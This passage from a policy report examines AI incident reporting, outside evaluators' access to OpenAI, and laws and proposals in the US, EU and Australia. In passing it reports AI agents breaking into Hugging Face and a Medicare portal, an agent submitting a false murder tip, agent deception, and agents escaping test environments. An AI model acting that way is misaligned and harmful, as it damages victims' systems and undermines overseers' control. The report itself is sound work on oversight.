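METR's assessment could provide a much-needed estimate of the share of failures that OpenAI's monitors catch in real activity, rather than in synthetic attacks. METR will have samples of the transcripts from the training run and the monitors' records, and can look for failures the monitors missed. But OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed, and the two have yet to agree on the scope of a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

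The publication terms could also conceal the sort of problem that came to light in July. Transluce isn't allowed to tell the public what it finds about internal-only models, and agents running on such a model were mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says a monitor was switched off for a month, but no record shows it and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

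Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce has six weeks. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and may talk only to certain staff. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He says that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

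OpenAI calls this a first phase and intends to give Transluce about eight more weeks, with broader access, in early 2027. OpenAI had not kept its pledge as of the November agreements, but those came only two months after the pledge, so it is too early to say that OpenAI has broken it.

### From contracts to legal duties

All these arrangements depend on contracts that a developer can decline to renew. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't change that. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, so six weeks for Transluce and employee-like access for METR can apparently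 both count towards the same pledge.

Illinois goes further and includes annual audits in its frontier AI law, SB 315. A yearly audit is well suited to checking whether a company follows its own safety rules, which OpenAI's four evaluators won't do, but less suited to investigating an incident. Wijk and colleagues reached their agreement with OpenAI 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, while an annual auditor might arrive many months later. Developers usually delete ordinary API transcripts after 30 days, so an auditor who asked for them in December would usually get transcripts covering only about 8% of the year.

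California lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the state still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". A registry of AI auditors, another Californian measure, could help by showing who offers such work, but being listed doesn't by itself entitle an auditor to see a transcript.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it require providers of general-purpose models to hand over documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission's AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. A provider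 that refuses risks the same fines as one that fails to report a serious incident.

These powers would let officials ask the questions that OpenAI excluded from the Hugging Face investigation, including how well its safeguards worked. Article 91 could allow them to demand transcripts, since these may be necessary to assess compliance. As with incident reports, the powers are weakest for research models that a company never releases.

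### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by NDTV see as a threat to independence. A company that can choose among several evaluators can pick the one likely to ask for the least. Reuters also reported that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

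Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. METR goes further and takes no payment for its assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though it accepts free access and computing credits. OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 of credits, less than 1% of the about $71 million that donors had promised METR in the six months to August 2026. Losing those credits would hurt METR much less than losing the access OpenAI gives it.

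Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its agreement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Its findings could still be excellent, but a company that OpenAI might one day buy is a poor choice to tell the public whether OpenAI is safe.

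Evaluators with no such ties may be hard to find because few people have the necessary expertise. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list 18 writers and advisers for their study of how to check on frontier developers. By the time it appeared in November 2026, one had moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the Californian office that receives incident reports, and another worked at Transluce.

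## What makes organisations report more?

Outside investigators can examine only a few incidents a year. Regulators learn of most others only if somebody inside a company decides to tell them. Most evidence on what influences that decision comes from older industries such as aviation and medicine. Most AI proposals from 2026 respond to incidents in developers' evaluations and training.

### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

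A company that reports an incident risks lawsuits, bad publicity and helping its competitors. A candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

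The benefits of reporting go mostly to others, such as developers who can avoid the same mistake. Few people in the field seem to object to it in principle. In a 2023 GovAI survey quoted by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, 96% of 51 respondents agreed that developers of advanced AI should report accidents and near misses to governments and to one another.

Reporting an incident costs a company c. Staying silent costs it L, but only if the incident is exposed anyway, which has probability q. A company that cared only about money would report if c were less than q × L, or equivalently if q were greater than c/L. In the table below, the fines are the legal maximums and the other costs are invented.

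| Situation | Cost of reporting | Cost if exposed after silence | Company reports if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | $2 million | $10 million | 20% |
| California's maximum fine | $2 million | $11 million | 18% |
| Protections that halve the cost of reporting | $1 million | $10 million | 10% |
| EU's maximum fine, for a turnover of $20 billion | $2 million | $610 million | 0.3% |

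With these numbers, California's fine gives companies little reason to report, and making reports safer would do much more to encourage reporting. The EU's fine could outweigh almost any cost of reporting, but only if the incident clearly falls under the law and the company expects a fine near the maximum.

Heavy penalties can also discourage reporting. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim cite evidence that companies that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Fewer records make exposure less likely, so these companies have less reason to report.

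An engineer who finds an incident wouldn't pay a fine imposed on the company, but could lose their job for speaking up. Wei and Heim report that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason individuals don't report, and that this fear persists even when reports are anonymous.

### Choices in the design of a reporting system

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine US industries. The most basic choice is whether a system exists to help people learn from failures or to hold somebody responsible for them. Few systems do both, because people are reluctant to describe their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. A government that wants both may need a separate system for learning, run by an agency that has no power to punish.

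Compulsory reporting usually covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, and can produce most of the reports a regulator receives. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database come from manufacturers that are legally required to file them. Voluntary systems can collect reports of milder events, and reports from people who have no legal duty to report.

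Near misses are much more common than harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that accepted only reports of harm would have missed most of these incidents.

Reports can be anonymous, meaning nobody knows who the reporter is, or confidential, meaning only the recipient knows. Anonymity protects the reporter better, but investigators can't ask follow-up questions, so they might never obtain the transcript of an agent incident.

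Allowing more kinds of people to report also helps. One study estimated that the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of these reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%. Such a high share is probably easier to reach for bird strikes than for agent incidents, because a bird often leaves remains or a dent on the aircraft.

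### Two million reports that aren't a rate

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the usual model for voluntary reporting. It collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others who work in aviation. The FAA regulates these workers, but NASA runs the system and has no power to punish anyone.

NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA can't use a report to take action against the person who sent it, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. Under FAA policy, somebody who broke a rule unintentionally can also avoid a fine or licence suspension if they report to NASA within ten days and have no recent record of violations. The FAA can still investigate using other evidence and record the violation.

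By 2023, ASRS, created in 1975, had received more than two million reports, an average of over 40,000 a year. This count doesn't measure how often accidents or near misses happen, because two pilots on the same flight may each report the same event, while another crew reports nothing. A pilot who has broken a rule has an extra reason to report, because a report may protect their licence. The count also rises if there are more flights, or if an airline encourages its staff to report more.

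The reports have revealed hazards that other sources missed. Learning what went wrong in an event requires a detailed account of it, but not a complete count of such events.

The Federal Railroad Administration copied the model, also with NASA as the administrator, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Wei and Heim say AI resembles rail because competing developers may not want to take part. There are also few frontier developers, so the absence of even one could leave a large gap.

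*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests using a bond to keep developers involved in a reporting scheme. Each developer would pay money in before joining and recover it in stages if it took part in good faith. The bond would give developers a reason to stay, but if the scheme were voluntary, they could still decline to pay in.

### When a legal duty isn't enough

US data breach laws show how a reporting duty can fail. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, assuming thieves couldn't read it. Kesari (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, found that companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

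The study suggests that the precise wording of a duty can affect how companies behave. Requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general also reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care when they expected to have to report. The study doesn't give the number of breaches that went unreported.

Car manufacturers also exploited vague wording. When US regulators asked them for documents about safety defects, they denied that the defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the same problems it had denied. California's law leaves similar room for dispute, because a developer must decide whether an agent's deception "materially" increased a catastrophic risk.

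### What reformers proposed in 2026

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September, argues that current rules don't ensure that companies report serious incidents or that anyone independent investigates them, and makes seven recommendations. Some of the examples of gaps in the table aren't GovAI's.

| Recommendation | A gap it could fill |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An agent's malicious code did no harm only because a maintainer rejected it |
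| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | EU duties may not apply to a research model that its developer never releases |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI could limit the questions investigators asked about the Hugging Face break-in |
| Require more reliable ways to attribute agents | Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | No AI law clearly requires anyone to keep a coding agent's transcript |
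| Pilot legal protection for early, candid reports | A report may later be used against the company in court |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | EU rules don't make developers routinely share lessons with the industry |

Legal protection would make reporting less risky. Better attribution would also help, because developers would have less to gain from keeping quiet if victims could identify them and expose the incident. Widening the definition of a reportable incident would help less on its own, because a company could still fail to report without being noticed.

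OpenAI made a narrower proposal on 21 August, asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed in an earlier version. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The legislative session was nearly over, so it was unclear whether the change could pass in time.

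OpenAI would limit serious incidents to conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify. The German wiki almost certainly wouldn't, because anyone could edit it. Claude's false murder tip and visa applications wouldn't either, since Claude submitted them through public forms. The proposal would therefore close the gap that embarrassed OpenAI in July but leave out many of the incidents that became public in September and October.

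Australia's Rapid Review, a government review of the OpenAI break-in at the Medicare statistics portal, made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. The government is to consider mandatory reporting and explore protections for companies and others who disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The eighth recommendation raises the possibility of criminal penalties, including an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

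These ideas could conflict. If a company thought its report could help convict it of the new offence, its lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible. Protection for reports would matter more if the criminal law became stricter, but Piper Alderman notes that the government's November announcement didn't mention such protection.

An Australian parliamentary committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI developers to report incidents as well as safety findings, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This would take some of the decision to report away from the company. The experts would have less reason than managers to protect the company's reputation.

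Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, think a focus on frontier developers is too narrow. New York's RAISE Act applies to models that take a lot of money and computing power to train. Matias and Zhang would instead judge risk by how autonomously an agent works, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. A small open-weight model with access to a company's payment system could then count as riskier than a larger model that only answers questions.

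Matias and Zhang propose supply-chain reports, which could come from the business that deploys an agent and from the people who use it. This proposal is the most relevant to customer use, but it involves far more organisations than the others, and many of them have no staff who could investigate an agent's behaviour. Matias and Zhang also want reporting to be less burdensome, because the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid it.

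### Objections to these proposals

Mandatory reporting of near misses could overwhelm regulators unless it covered only events that somebody at the company had confirmed. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful incidents. At the upper end, a developer with ten harmful incidents a year would have 3,000 near misses. If an official spent half an hour on each, that would take 1,500 hours, or less than a year's work for one person. But if the company forwarded every internal transcript its monitors flagged, at Anthropic's rate of 100,000 a week, spending five minutes on each would take more than 200 people. Companies could report the mildest confirmed events as monthly totals.

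A company that has to report only the flags it confirms could avoid reporting by confirming very few. Regulators could limit this by occasionally checking a sample of the flags it dismissed.

Legal protection might also shield companies that were careless. The Australian committee's final report proposes limiting how regulators can use a company's disclosure, without excusing the conduct it describes. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators couldn't use the required information to impose penalties, but could still investigate independently and penalise the company on other evidence. Aviation uses a similar approach. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because investigators would learn from the disclosure where to look, and the company could argue that all the later evidence came from it.

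Detailed reports also carry a security risk. If a developer describes how an agent escaped its test environment, attackers or other agents might use the same method before anyone fixes the weakness. Australia's government has published the Rapid Review's recommendations but not its full report, and the prime minister suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

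A company can send the details to the government in confidence and publish them once the weakness is gone. This works for a misconfigured network, which engineers can fix, but less well for a model's tendency to exceed its instructions, which may have no single fix. In that case the public could still learn the date, the kind of harm and the setting, but not the method.

The largest developers may also shape the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI's proposal for California would probably exclude its own wiki incident. The Next Web also quotes a journalist who suspects that OpenAI benefits from telling people how good its unreleased models are at hacking.

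Regulators need developers' knowledge, and there is precedent for involving industry. To win the aviation industry's trust, the FAA involved it early in designing ASRS. Regulators can guard against undue influence from developers by applying each proposed definition to a list of known incidents before adopting it. If a definition excluded the wiki incident, its supporters would have to explain why. Matias and Zhang also want strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest.

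### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about incidents that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and update them every month on the investigation.

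These protections probably wouldn't have helped the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the German wiki, because they spoke to journalists and the wiki fell well short of a catastrophic risk. An engineer outside the safety teams might have no protection under SB 53, although other employment laws could apply.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be broader. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and protect people who report that a company has failed to deal with a substantial danger, even if the company hasn't broken a law. It would still offer little protection to somebody who reported a minor incident such as the false murder tip.

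Employees who can't legally be fired for speaking up may still stay silent if they would lose valuable shares by doing so. Former employees of AI companies told a committee of British MPs about restrictive contracts and financial disincentives, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) covers mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection in its chapter on gaps in British safeguards.

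### Channels for the public

California has a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but most incidents that users would notice fall outside that category. New York's RAISE Act appears to provide a similar channel through a new office, DIGIT. If an agent deleted a small business's customer database, that would not count as a critical safety incident in either state.

Most users might not think to report a problem to a government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of the retailer is the company that sells the agent, which has a reason to keep complaints quiet. A law could require that company to collect complaints and pass on the serious ones.

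A duty to report also needs a clear place to send reports. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The US Coast Guard runs a single centre that receives reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each one to the right agency. A similar centre for AI incidents would let victims ask for help without first working out whether an agent, its developer or a human hacker was responsible.

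### How to read a rise in reports

If a reform works, the number of reports should rise, so an analyst has to separate that effect from any change in how often agents cause incidents.

Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports in the quarter before a reform and 120 in the quarter after it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) To compare the two quarters, an analyst could make four adjustments:

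1. Remove old incidents that companies disclosed because of the reform. There are 12 of these, all from earlier years, which leaves 108.
2. Remove incidents that count only under the new, wider definition. There are 48, which leaves 60.
3. Allow for better detection. In tests with planted incidents, companies' monitoring caught 40% before the reform and 50% after it. Dividing by those shares gives about 100 incidents in the first quarter and 120 in the second.
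4. Allow for greater use. Agents completed one million runs in the first quarter and 1.5 million in the second, so the rate fell from 100 incidents per million runs to 80.

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 40 | 120 |
| After removing old incidents | 40 | 108 |
| Under the old definition | 40 | 60 |
| After allowing for detection | 100 | 120 |
| Per million runs | 100 | 80 |

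Reports tripled while the estimated incident rate fell by a fifth. This estimate assumes that companies reported the same share of the incidents they detected in both quarters. If the reform made them more willing to report, the rate fell by more than that. The estimate also assumes that monitors catch real incidents as often as planted ones, which probably overstates detection in both quarters.

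Companies would need to give the regulator dates for each incident, the number of agent runs and the results of their detection tests. The regulator would also have to record which incidents met the old definition. Companies could reasonably object to publishing some of this, but the regulator could collect it in confidence and publish the adjusted rate.

A more direct check is to run the same monitor, with the same settings, over random samples of transcripts from before and after the reform, so that detection and definitions stay constant. This requires very large samples for rare incidents, and it isn't possible if the company has deleted the older transcripts.

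Incidents that are hard to hide provide another check. If reports of near misses triple but the number of deleted databases per million runs stays the same, companies have probably become more willing to report. If the rate of deleted databases triples too, agents have probably become more dangerous. Kesari's study of data breaches used this kind of measure, counting consumer complaints instead of company reports. A regulator could count complaints from website and database owners, as long as the reform hadn't also made complaining easier.
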